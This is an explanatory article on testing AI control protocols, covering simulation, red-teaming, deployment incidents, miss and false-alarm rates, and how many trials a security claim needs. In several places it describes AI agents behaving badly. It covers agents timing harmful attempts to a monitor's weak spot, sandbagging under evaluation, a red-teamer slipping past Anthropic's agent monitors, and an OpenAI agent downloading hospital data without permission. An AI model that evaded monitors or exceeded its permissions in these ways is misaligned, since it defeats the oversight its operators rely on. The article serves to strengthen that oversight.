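# How to evaluate the security of AI control protocols: simulation, red-teaming and deployment evidence

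## What is tested, and the three kinds of evidence

A control protocol is an arrangement of monitoring, restrictions and human review meant to keep an AI system's actions acceptable even if the system tries to cause harm. Companies want these protocols because they now give long tasks to AI agents, which use tools, change files and act on the web with little human supervision. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can yet train an agent and give a quantitative guarantee that it will avoid a given kind of harm. Designers of control protocols therefore assume that the agent's aims may be wrong and ask whether the safeguards would hold anyway.

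In a control protocol, a person or program monitors the agent's actions or written reasoning and can raise an alarm. Restrictions limit the files, accounts and networks the agent can reach. Human reviewers read some sessions and can halt the agent or undo its work.

A hypothetical company's agents run 200,000 sessions a month, where a session is one agent's work on one task from start to finish. The company's reviewers can read 3,000 of them. They read 1,000 that the monitor flagged and 2,000 chosen at random from those it did not flag, which leaves 197,000 unread. The company wants to know whether this arrangement would catch an agent that tried to steal its data or sabotage its code.

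### Why this differs from testing a skill

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts the findings into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards). A skill test provides evidence about means, while a test of a control protocol mostly provides evidence about opportunity. Opportunity depends on both the agent and the safeguards, so a monitor that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for its successor.

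The average score in a skill test can be taken roughly at face value because the tester picks the tasks, but an agent intent on harm chooses when to act. Suppose the company's monitor catches 99% of harmful attempts in ordinary coding, which makes up 95% of sessions, and only 60% in database maintenance, which makes up the rest. The monitor would catch about 97% of attempts spread evenly across all sessions, but only 60% of those made by an agent that waits for a maintenance job. The tester should therefore care far more about the weak spot than about the average, at least when the agent can find it.

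That last condition gave some reassurance in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but were much worse at stealth and at modelling an adversary. METR also expected unauthorised groups of agents to become substantially harder to shut down within months, so this reassurance is unlikely to last.

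A skill test also depends on the model trying its best. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models did worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. An agent with harmful aims has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test, so testers have to account for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

Misbehavior may also be too rare for random sampling to catch reliably. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.4 gamed its training in a way the researchers call calculator hacking 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, the invented company would have about 70 such sessions a month, and the 2,000 sessions it reads at random would include an average of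 0.7. Deliberate sabotage could be much rarer than a habit like this, which a model repeats whenever the occasion arises. It might occur once in a year's 2.4 million sessions, or not at all.

A control protocol's failure is harder to notice than a failed skill test, where the program crashes or the sum is wrong, because the protocol fails by not raising an alarm. A month without a confirmed incident is therefore equally consistent with agents that attempted nothing and agents that escaped detection. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and in none of them did an agent take effective steps to disable monitors or erase its logs. That is mildly reassuring, but an agent that had done so would also have had a good chance of staying out of the catalogue, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not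 reported much more severe incidents.

### Simulated tests, red-team exercises and deployment evidence

A simulated test is a trial in a constructed or replayed setting where no real harm can result. In a simple example, Williams and colleagues took past conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used an AI grader to count the misbehaviour in those replies and forecast the rate after release. After the release, they ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast. When the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

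They were testing a model, not a protocol, but the same method can be used for protocols. The company could replay stored tasks with its monitor, restrictions and reviewers all in place. It would have to instruct the agent to attempt some harm, because ordinary traffic contains almost no harmful attempts. (Williams and colleagues also regard purpose-built stress tests as crucial for very unlikely events.) In a simulation, the tester sets the conditions, can repeat them many times, and can swap one monitor for another while keeping everything else the same. Simulation is the best source of evidence on how a protocol performs under chosen conditions, but it gives no information about conditions that nobody thought to choose.

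A red-team exercise is an authorised attempt, by people or programs, to defeat a safeguard in order to find its weaknesses. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. The researcher, acting in place of an AI model, got past existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors did not read the researcher's private notes, and METR judged that they would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had. Today's most capable models do their hard thinking in written reasoning that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

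Red-teaming is best at showing whether a determined adversary can find a weakness, and the exercise answered that question. One success is enough to show that a weakness exists, but a failure to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists. Bengio and colleagues note that red teams often overlook faults, particularly when they have little access or few resources, and that the make-up of the team, its instructions and the number of rounds can all change the result. A red team's success rate also doesn't predict how often real agents will succeed, because the company's agents may not be trying to break in every day, as the METR researcher did for three weeks.

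Deployment evidence is what people learn from a system in real use, through logs, audits, alarms and incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a page on which OpenAI had listed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a real government website without permission. Some of the 19 cases arose while OpenAI was training or testing a model, before any customer had used it. Such cases can still be deployment evidence, because a session is no longer a simulation once the agent can reach outside systems and cause harm.

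Deployment evidence is the best guide to what happens in practice, because the setting is real. It also shows how the people and procedures around the agent perform. All four incidents that OpenAI added in mid-October took place in June, and the company did not know about three of them until August or September. A test of the monitor alone would not have exposed that delay. The weakness of this evidence is that the count of nineteen incidents can't be converted into a rate, because OpenAI can look up how many sessions the agents ran but nobody can look up how many incidents went unnoticed.

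### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates describe how well a protocol tells harmful sessions from harmless ones. The miss rate is the share of harmful attempts that the protocol fails to catch. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that are flagged. Suppose that in one month 20 of the invented company's 200,000 sessions contain a harmful attempt, and that the monitor sorts them like this:

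| | Harmful attempt | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 984 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 198,996 | 199,000 |
| Total | 20 | 199,980 | 200,000 |

The false-alarm rate is 984 out of 199,980, or about 0.5%. People often confuse it with the share of alarms that are false, which for the same monitor in the same month is 984 out of 1,000, or 98.4%. Because harmless sessions are so common, even a low false-alarm rate can leave reviewers with almost nothing but false alarms to read.

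The monitor missed 4 of the 20 attempts. Suppose also that a tired reviewer passed one of the 16 flagged attempts as harmless. The protocol then missed 5 of 20, or 25%, although the monitor alone missed only 20%. A security claim about the whole protocol should use the higher figure. The random readings are unlikely to help, because each unflagged session has about a 1 in 100 chance of being sampled, so the chance that reviewers read any of the 4 attempts the monitor missed is about 4%.

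Making the monitor more sensitive can raise the miss rate if reviewers can't keep up with the alarms. Suppose the monitor now flags 18 of the 20 attempts, but its false-alarm rate rises to 1%. That produces about 2,000 false alarms a month, and the reviewers still have time for only 1,000 flagged sessions. If they read them in no particular order, they will read about 9 of the 18 flagged attempts. If an alarm stops nothing until a person has read the session, the miss rate rises from 25% to at least 55%. To judge the protocol, readers therefore need the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the reviewers' capacity.

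The false-alarm rate is also easier to measure than the miss rate. Harmless sessions are plentiful, so a few weeks of ordinary use give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. Measuring the miss rate requires knowing how many harmful attempts there were, including those that nobody noticed. In a simulated test, the tester knows this number (the "20" in the table) because they planted the attempts, but in live use the company does not know it.

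### Whether a result means what it seems to mean

A miss rate of 25% is only as reliable as the test that produced it. Methodologists have standard terms for the ways a seemingly sound result can mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes these terms from the work of Shadish, Cook and Campbell and adapts them to experiments in which some people get access to AI and others do not. The terms also apply to control protocols with little change.

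Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If the company runs its monitor over 100 old sessions in which an agent deleted the wrong files by accident, and the monitor flags 97, its miss rate for accidental deletions is 3%. The miss rate for deliberate deletions may be higher, because an agent that deletes files on purpose may try to make the deletion look routine. Scoring can also undermine validity. In the case of the hospital data, Forlini reports that the AI model grading the agent's work did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. A count of violations based on those grades would have reflected the grader's performance as much as the agent's behaviour.

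Internal validity is the degree to which a difference between two results comes from the cause the tester has in mind. Suppose the company installs a new monitor in March and confirmed incidents fall from 12 to 4. The new monitor may deter agents, or it may miss more incidents. If the company also moved to a new model in March, the agents themselves may have changed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists updates to the AI system during a study as a threat, and recommends keeping the model version fixed until the study ends. A company that serves customers can seldom freeze everything for a month, but it can run the old and new monitors over the same stored sessions, which is a large part of the case for simulation.

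External validity is the degree to which a result holds in the setting it is meant to inform. Williams and colleagues provide an unusually clear example because they recorded a forecast and then checked it. Their simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At that rate, the invented company would see 70 such sessions a month instead of the 3 it expected. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the live one. If a team with OpenAI's access to its own traffic can be that wrong about a common behavior, a forecast about deliberate sabotage deserves much less trust.

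Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of dangerous traits such as strategic deception and self-preservation, with three authors rating each study separately. None achieved high external validity. The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, so the findings are dated, but testing newer models would not remove the difficulty. Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never reach high external validity for the most dangerous traits, because a fully realistic test would put real people at risk.

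Making a simulation more realistic helps only if it becomes more realistic in the right respects. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) argue in *AI Sandboxes* that a test environment has no overall level of realism, only realism about the features that matter for a particular claim. For example, if reviewers have an hour for each session in the simulation but four minutes in the real deployment, the simulation is a poor guide to the miss rate, even if it replicates the company's servers down to the file names.

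## Stating the security claim before testing

A company needs to state what its protocol should achieve before a tester can decide which features of a simulation need to be realistic, or whether a miss rate of 25% is good enough. "The protocol is secure" is too vague, because no test result could contradict it. If a red team steals a file, the company can always reply that a real agent would have had less time, or that the file was unimportant. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of AI red-teaming in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They argue that researchers often go straight from a vague concept such as safety to attack methods and success rates, without first deciding what they want to measure.

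In the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, British government guidance on testing safeguards against misuse, the first step is to state a requirement. The Institute's example turns a policy that users are not allowed to carry out cyber attacks with a model into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. This is an improvement, since one successful attack would refute it. But few safeguards work every time, so nearly every protocol would fail such a requirement, and the company would be no wiser about how good its own protocol is. It needs a claim with numbers, such as this one:

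> Over the next three months, an agent running on our current model will succeed in at most 10% of its attempts to copy customer records out of the company, even if it has read the monitor's instructions and makes up to 10 attempts a month. Our reviewers will read at most 1,000 flagged sessions a month, and we will delay at most 0.5% of harmless sessions.

Given enough simulated attempts, a test could show that this claim is false.

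### The parts of the claim

The company has to name the harm precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it happened. Biringer and Danneels, in *Risk Assessment Methodology for Protecting Our Critical Physical Infrastructures*, first describe the site and then list the events the site must prevent. They also draw a fault tree, a diagram of how each event could happen. Customer records could leave the company by email, through an upload, or inside code that an agent publishes, and a monitor that watches only uploads covers just one of these routes. The company must also decide where the harm begins. An agent might open records it does not need, pack them into a file and send it. The miss rate will depend on which of these steps counts as theft.

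The claim should also describe the adversary's abilities. Security engineers call this description the design basis threat, and for a physical site it covers the number of attackers, their methods, their tools and the acts they are willing to commit. For an AI agent, the company should state the model, the tools and time available to it, what it knows about the monitor, and whether several copies can work together.

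An agent that knows about the monitor can be much harder to catch. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a trial of programs that detect break-ins to computer networks. Their detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to them. An agent that has read the monitor's instructions can look for such an attack. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011), a review of security at American nuclear weapons sites, recommends planning for a range of adversary capabilities. The company could do this by stating one miss rate for an agent that knows nothing about the monitor and another for an agent that has read the monitor's instructions.

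The risk from a given miss rate depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and ten agents try at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If one agent tries repeatedly and the company shuts it down the first time it is caught, the chance is 10%, because the agent gets a second try only after a success. The claim should therefore state what the company does after it catches an attempt. The 65% assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model may all find the same gap or all overlook it.

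A security claim that doesn't state a period is hard to refute, and people may keep relying on it after it stops being true. At 10 attempts a month and a 10% success rate, the company should expect up to 3 thefts in three months and up to 12 in a year. The claim should also lapse whenever the company changes the model or the monitor. The AI Security Institute advises regular reassessment even if nothing inside the company changes, because people develop new attacks after a safeguard has passed its tests.

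The reviewers' budget covers the number of sessions, the time spent on each, and how soon a reviewer gets to it. Reviewing 1,000 sessions a month takes 67 hours at four minutes each, but would occupy about six people full time at an hour each. Biringer and Danneels count an alarm as a detection only once somebody has judged it valid, so an alarm that a guard dismisses as a nuisance is a miss. They also require the site to delay the intruder until the guards arrive. If an upload takes ten minutes and a reviewer opens the alarm six hours later, the protocol has recorded the theft but not prevented it, unless it holds uploads for approval.

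Finally, the company has to limit the loss of useful work, because a protocol that halts every agent would never miss an attempt. The National Research Council's committee found that tighter security after September 11, 2001 had made much of the weapons sites' main work far more burdensome. The company's limit of 0.5% allows it to delay about 1,000 harmless sessions a month. These delays may be trivial or serious, depending on how long they last and whether they affect the most valuable jobs.

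### From a miss rate to expected harm

The miss rate is one factor in the quantity that the company ultimately cares about, which is how much harm to expect:

expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the protocol misses it × chance that the company cannot undo the damage × cost of that damage

Biringer and Danneels use a similar formula for physical sites, multiplying the likelihood of an attack by the chance that security fails and by the consequence. *Critical Infrastructure Systems of Systems Assessment Methodology* (DePoy, Phelan and colleagues, 2006) also accounts for sites that recover from a successful attack before serious consequences follow. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent will try to sabotage the company's code this year, a 10% chance that the protocol will miss the attempt, and a 50% chance that the company will be unable to repair the code before it causes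 $10 million of damage. The expected harm is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. Halving any of the three chances halves the expected harm, so better backups could reduce it as much as a better monitor. Backups would do almost nothing to reduce the harm from stolen records, because the company can't undo the copying.

The company can measure its ability to undo damage fairly directly, for example by wrecking a copy of a database in a simulated test and timing the repair. How long real incidents go unnoticed matters just as much, and deployment evidence shows this. OpenAI did not learn of three June incidents until August or September. A company that takes that long to notice damage could not rely on backups that it deletes after 30 days.

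Simulated tests and red-team exercises provide the best evidence of how likely a protocol is to miss an attack. Ordinary deployment records provide much less, unless the company plants harmless imitations of attacks among them.

The chance of an attempt is the hardest factor to estimate. Live records contain only the attempts that somebody noticed. A simulation can give an agent the opportunity to misbehave, but an agent that recognises the test may decline. Even for a common habit, the forecast by Williams and colleagues was too low by a factor of about 21. Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, lists what an analyst would have to predict about human attackers: whether some group will come to exist, want the outcome, find a weakness, obtain the tools, accept the risk of failure, and prefer this target to every other. Part of this is easier with AI, since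 the company knows that its agents exist and what tools they have, and can run the same model thousands of times. But it cannot easily observe the model's choices in situations that the model believes are real.

Wyss also objects that the factors are not independent, because attackers consider their chance of success before deciding to attack. A better monitor might therefore reduce the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed, which would make any earlier estimate of the number of attempts out of date. But if an AI agent attempts harm only when it expects to escape detection, the protocol will miss a larger share of real attempts than of attempts that a tester orders at random moments.

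DePoy and colleagues assume that the attack happens rather than estimate the chance of an attempt. They multiply the chance that it succeeds by its consequence and call the result conditional risk. Because the attacker chooses the route, they take the highest value over all routes rather than the sum or average. Suppose the company's monitor misses 10% of thefts by email, which would cost $1 million each, and 2% of thefts from the backup server, which would cost $20 million each. The conditional risk is $100,000 for email and $400,000 for the backup server, so the company should report the risk for the backup server, even though the monitor misses a smaller share of thefts there.

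This assumption makes the claim conditional. "If an agent tries, it will succeed at most 10% of the time" is compatible with 12 thefts a year if there are 120 attempts, and with one theft in a thousand years if there is one attempt a century. The company cannot use such a claim to work out its expected losses, or to decide whether its next million dollars should go to the monitor or to protection against ordinary burglars. The conditional claim is still the better one to test, because it doesn't depend on guesses about the agent's motives.

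A security evaluation depends on which attacks the tester can imagine. The National Research Council's committee advised against full probabilistic risk assessment for the weapons sites, mainly because nobody had a comprehensive basis for defining an adversary's possible strategies or their chances of success. The same problem remains when an evaluation assumes that an attack will occur. An AI company can simulate far more attacks than a weapons site can stage, but thousands of runs of familiar strategies provide little information about an unfamiliar one.

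Wyss prefers to measure how difficult the easiest serious attack is, arguing that difficulty changes more slowly and predictably than likelihood. METR's exercise at Anthropic can be described this way: one skilled person with three weeks could get past the monitors, provided the monitors could not read that person's private notes. A company could usefully publish a similar sentence alongside its miss rate.

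### Why the miss rate needs an affordable false-alarm rate

Suppose that 10 of the company's 200,000 sessions in a month contain a harmful attempt, and that the monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It raises 9 true alarms and, from the 199,990 harmless sessions, about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is true. The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

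share of alarms that are true = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the base rate (the share of all sessions that are harmful, here 0.005%), *d* is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Anyone who hears "catches 90%" and concludes that an alarm is probably right has ignored *b*, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson argues that when harmful events are this rare, the false-alarm rate limits what a detector can do. If the company's monitor caught every attempt, the share of its alarms that are true would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%, whereas cutting its false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise the share to 8.3%. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could flag only about 1 in 22,000 harmless sessions. Axelsson gives the example of a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers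 two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true.

False alarms reduce the reviewers' trust as well as taking up their time. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he cites research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. For the company's reviewers, 99% of the alarms would be false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats acting on every alarm as too costly and ignoring alarms as making the detector useless, so it proposes policies for how to respond. The company might have a second AI model read the alarms first. That model would not get bored, but it would miss some attempts, and the company would have to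 include those in the protocol's miss rate.

Most monitors score each session and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, so the company can achieve almost any miss rate if it accepts enough false alarms. The table shows three settings of a hypothetical monitor, assuming reviewers read 1,000 alarms a month in no particular order.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful sessions flagged, of 10 | Total alarms | Harmful sessions that reviewers read, on average |
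|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 6 | about 106 | 6.0 |
| 0.5% | 9 | about 1,009 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 9.9 | about 10,009 | 1.0 |

With this many reviewers, the 5% setting is by far the worst choice, even though the monitor's own miss rate is lowest there, at 1% of attempts. Even the 0.5% setting narrowly breaks the company's claim, because the reviewers run out of time with nine alarms unread and the protocol misses 10.8% of attempts. Reading the most suspicious sessions first would help, but it amounts to moving the threshold to the point where the monitor raises 1,000 alarms, so the claim should use the miss rate at that point.

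The company must also state the unit for the false-alarm rate, such as actions or sessions. If the monitor judges single actions with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and a session contains 200 actions, it will flag about 63% of harmless sessions, assuming that false alarms are independent. A reader who took 0.5% as the rate per session would expect about 1,000 flagged sessions a month instead of about 126,000.

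### Fixing the claim, the scoring rule and the stopping rule

A precise claim is of little use if the company can reinterpret it after seeing the results. Suppose a tester runs 100 simulated thefts. The protocol stops 80 in time and raises an alarm on 6 after the data has left. Another 8 raise no alarm but fail because the agent makes a mistake, and the remaining 6 succeed unnoticed. If the company counts only the unnoticed successes as misses, the miss rate is 6%. If it adds the late alarms, the rate is 12%, and if it also adds the failed attempts that raised no alarm, the rate is 20%. Each choice is defensible, but the company's 10% claim holds only under the first.

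Real evaluations are just as sensitive to the scoring rule. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored answers, and used a language model to judge whether the models had refused a request. A simple keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, warns that evaluators can choose a scoring method that makes their results look better. Fixing the rule in advance removes that choice, though it doesn't make the rule correct.

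The company also needs to state its stopping rule before testing. A protocol that truly misses 20% of attempts has about a 7% chance of missing at most one in a batch of 20. If the company can run up to ten batches and stop at the first good one, the chance of at least one such result rises to 51%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes an audit procedure for AI research agents that addresses this problem. The auditors set a total allowance for error before they begin, and every audit they start uses up part of it, even if they never finish. Under such a rule, the company could still run ten batches, but each would have to meet a much stricter standard.

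The company should also decide before testing how strong the evidence must be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives this threshold from how harmful each of the two possible errors would be. Suppose that deploying an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that before the test the system seemed equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The company should then deploy only if the test result is at least 100 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. Because these inputs are partly guesses, the company should write them down before the test, so that it can't choose them to suit the result.

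Researchers call this written commitment preregistration, and Gringras describes it as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting evaluations, includes a check for a publicly verifiable plan, or a timestamped equivalent, made before the evaluation was complete. The timestamped version suits control protocols because an agent might read a public description of the test. The company could leave a sealed copy with an outside auditor.

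Preregistration does not guarantee a good plan. Gringras registered questions meant to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and later realised that they tested no safety property. Because the original plan was on record, Gringras had to add the replacement questions in a dated addendum, where readers can see the change. A company that discovers halfway through a test that its definition of theft omits email can also publish the correction in a dated addendum.

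Red-teamers need more freedom, since a fixed list of attacks would keep them from finding new ones. The company can specify the harm, the adversary's access, the scoring and the end date in advance, and let the team choose its methods. If the team finds a weakness outside the registered claim, the company should repair it, report it as an exploratory finding, and write a new claim to test the repair.

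## How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the company stages 20 simulated thefts and its protocol catches them all. The observed miss rate is zero, but a protocol that misses 10% of thefts would also catch 20 in a row about 12% of the time. The company can rule out a given miss rate only if a protocol with that rate would probably have missed at least one of the staged thefts, so ruling out lower rates takes more trials.

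### When the protocol catches every attempt

Let *p* be the true miss rate. The protocol catches any one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, so if the trials are independent it catches *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the miss rate, the smaller this probability. The upper confidence bound at 95% is the miss rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

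With 59 attempts, all caught, the bound is just under 5%. Lowering it to just under 1% takes 299 attempts, again all caught. For *n* attempts, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

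The 95% confidence level means that a protocol with a miss rate of 5% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. A protocol that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how many of the tested protocols are bad. Suppose the company tests 100 designs, of which 90 miss 5% of attempts and 10 miss 0.1%. About 14 designs would catch all 59 attempts, and about 4 of those would be bad.

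If the protocol misses one attempt, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one miss, which is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), before setting the total to 5%. This raises the number of trials needed from 59 to 93. The table gives the number of trials needed for three claims. Its last column shows how often a fairly good protocol, with a true miss rate of 1%, would pass the test for the 5% claim.

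| Misses allowed | Trials for "below 10%" | Trials for "below 5%" | Trials for "below 1%" | Chance that a protocol with a 1% miss rate passes the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

A test that allows no misses needs the fewest trials, but it rejects this protocol almost half the time. The company's stopping rule should specify which row of the table applies. If the company could extend the test from 59 trials to 93 after one miss, a protocol that misses 5% of attempts would pass 7.5% of the time.

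The company also has to start counting again after it repairs a fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired software seems to be to run it for a long time. If the company rewrites the monitor's instructions after a miss, the 58 attempts that the old monitor caught are evidence about a monitor it no longer uses. It can easily replay those attempts on the new monitor, but it also needs new ones, since the rewrite may have fixed only the case that prompted it.

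### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur applies the same arithmetic to the public sets of harmful requests that developers use to test whether a model will comply. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 requests. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass this test 59% of the time. To reduce that chance below 5%, the tester would need almost 3,000 requests. The same numbers apply to a control protocol, with attempts in place of requests and misses in place of harmful answers.

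Whether 520 clean trials are worth much therefore depends on the claim. They are far more than the company needs for its claim of a 10% miss rate, and far too few for a claim of 0.1%. Kaur measures the difference with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Under one, the system fails at an elevated rate *p*. Under the other, it fails at an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is a fraction such as one half. For a clean result,

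likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 strongly favours the safer hypothesis. Suppose the two hypotheses seem equally likely before the test. If the hypotheses are failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, 520 trials without a failure give a ratio of 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

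The formula also gives the lowest failure rate at which a clean test can reach a chosen standard of evidence. If *N* is the largest number of independent trials that the tester can run, and *τ* is the likelihood ratio that the result must reach, the boundary is approximately

*p* = −ln *τ* / (*N*(1 − *r*))

In the earlier example, the company should deploy only if the result is at least 100 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, so *τ* is 0.01. If it can run 5,000 attempts and *r* is one half, the boundary is about 0.18%. A clean result could then distinguish a miss rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1% to that standard. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% would take 9,204 attempts. With 100,000 attempts, the boundary falls to about 1 in 11,000. Kaur argues that below the boundary, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

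That advice is sound, but "boundary" is too sharp a word, because the evidence weakens gradually as failures become rarer. Where the line falls also depends on which hypotheses the tester compares. Distinguishing a 1% miss rate from 0.5% to the hundredfold standard takes 915 clean trials, but distinguishing it from 0.1% takes only 509. Kaur also assumes that the attacks have a fair chance of succeeding against a bad system. Testers can check this with a positive control, a case known to contain the fault.

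How much a single failure matters also depends on the failure rate, so treating any failure in a large test as damning is right for rare harms but not for common ones. If the two hypotheses are failure rates of 0.001% and 0.0005%, a clean run of 520 trials barely changes the odds, while one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. If they are 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 trials favours the safer system, because the worse system would have produced about five.

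A tester who can't run more trials can sometimes count a more frequent event instead. Kaur notes that a stricter scoring rule raises the measured rate, which can lift it above the boundary. The company could count every attempt that got past the monitor, even if the network restrictions then blocked it. It would have more failures to analyse, but to work out how often both safeguards fail, it would need to know whether they tend to fail on the same attempts.

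Comparing two systems takes more trials than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 trials of each system for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, whereas 299 trials without a failure are enough to bound one system's rate at 1%. With 520 trials of each, the chance of detecting the improvement is about 23%. A company that tests its old and new monitors on a few hundred attempts each will often see no significant difference, even if the new one fails half as often.

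### Related test cases count for less

The calculations so far assume independent trials, but testers usually write a few scenarios and produce many versions of each. If the monitor catches one version, it will probably catch the next, so each further version adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*
effective sample = *n* / design effect

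Here *m* is the average number of trials in a group, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are. *ρ* is 0 if results in the same group are no more alike than results in different groups, and 1 if every trial in a group has the same result.

Suppose the company writes 12 theft scenarios, makes 25 versions of each, and catches all 300 attempts. If it treats the attempts as independent, the upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 1.0%. If *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, the effective sample is 88, and the bound rises to about 3.3%. If *ρ* is 1, the company effectively has only 12 trials, and the bound is 22%. It would do better to write 60 scenarios with 5 versions of each. With *ρ* at 0.1, those 300 attempts would be equivalent to 214 independent ones, for a bound of about 1.4%.

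Kaur warns that putting the effective sample into the zero-failure formula is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model in which the failure rate varies from group to group. But under any model, a clean test contains no information about *ρ*, because if the protocol catches everything, the results are identical both within and across groups. The company has to take *ρ* from an earlier test that produced misses, or assume a pessimistic value and say so.

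Testers can also lose track of what counts as one independent trial. Kaur gives the example of the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response (between 0.33% and 3.09%, at 95% confidence), but not the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users.

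In a red-team exercise, a single trial may include many probes. If an expert sends 100 probes and adjusts each one based on the last, Kaur counts them all as one trial, so the company can't enter them in the formula as 100.

### Averages against an adversary who chooses

As the database-maintenance example showed, an average can hide a weak spot that an agent may choose to exploit, and running more trials of the same mix does not help. Suppose the testers sort the possible thefts into ten families, such as email, upload and published code. The protocol always catches thefts from nine of the families and catches those from the tenth half the time. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the protocol will catch 95% of attempts on average. An agent that picks a family at random will succeed in 5% of its attempts, but one that knows about the weak family can use it every time and succeed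 in 50%. A company that can't tell which agent it has should plan for the 50% success rate.

A weakness as large as 50% would show up in most tests, but smaller ones are easier to overlook. Suppose the protocol misses 10% of attempts in the tenth family instead, and the company spreads 59 attempts evenly, with about six in each family. The protocol will catch all six from the weak family 53% of the time. The company would then report, correctly, that the protocol's average miss rate is below 5%, since the true average is 1%. But an agent that chose the weak family would succeed 10% of the time, which is twice the reported limit.

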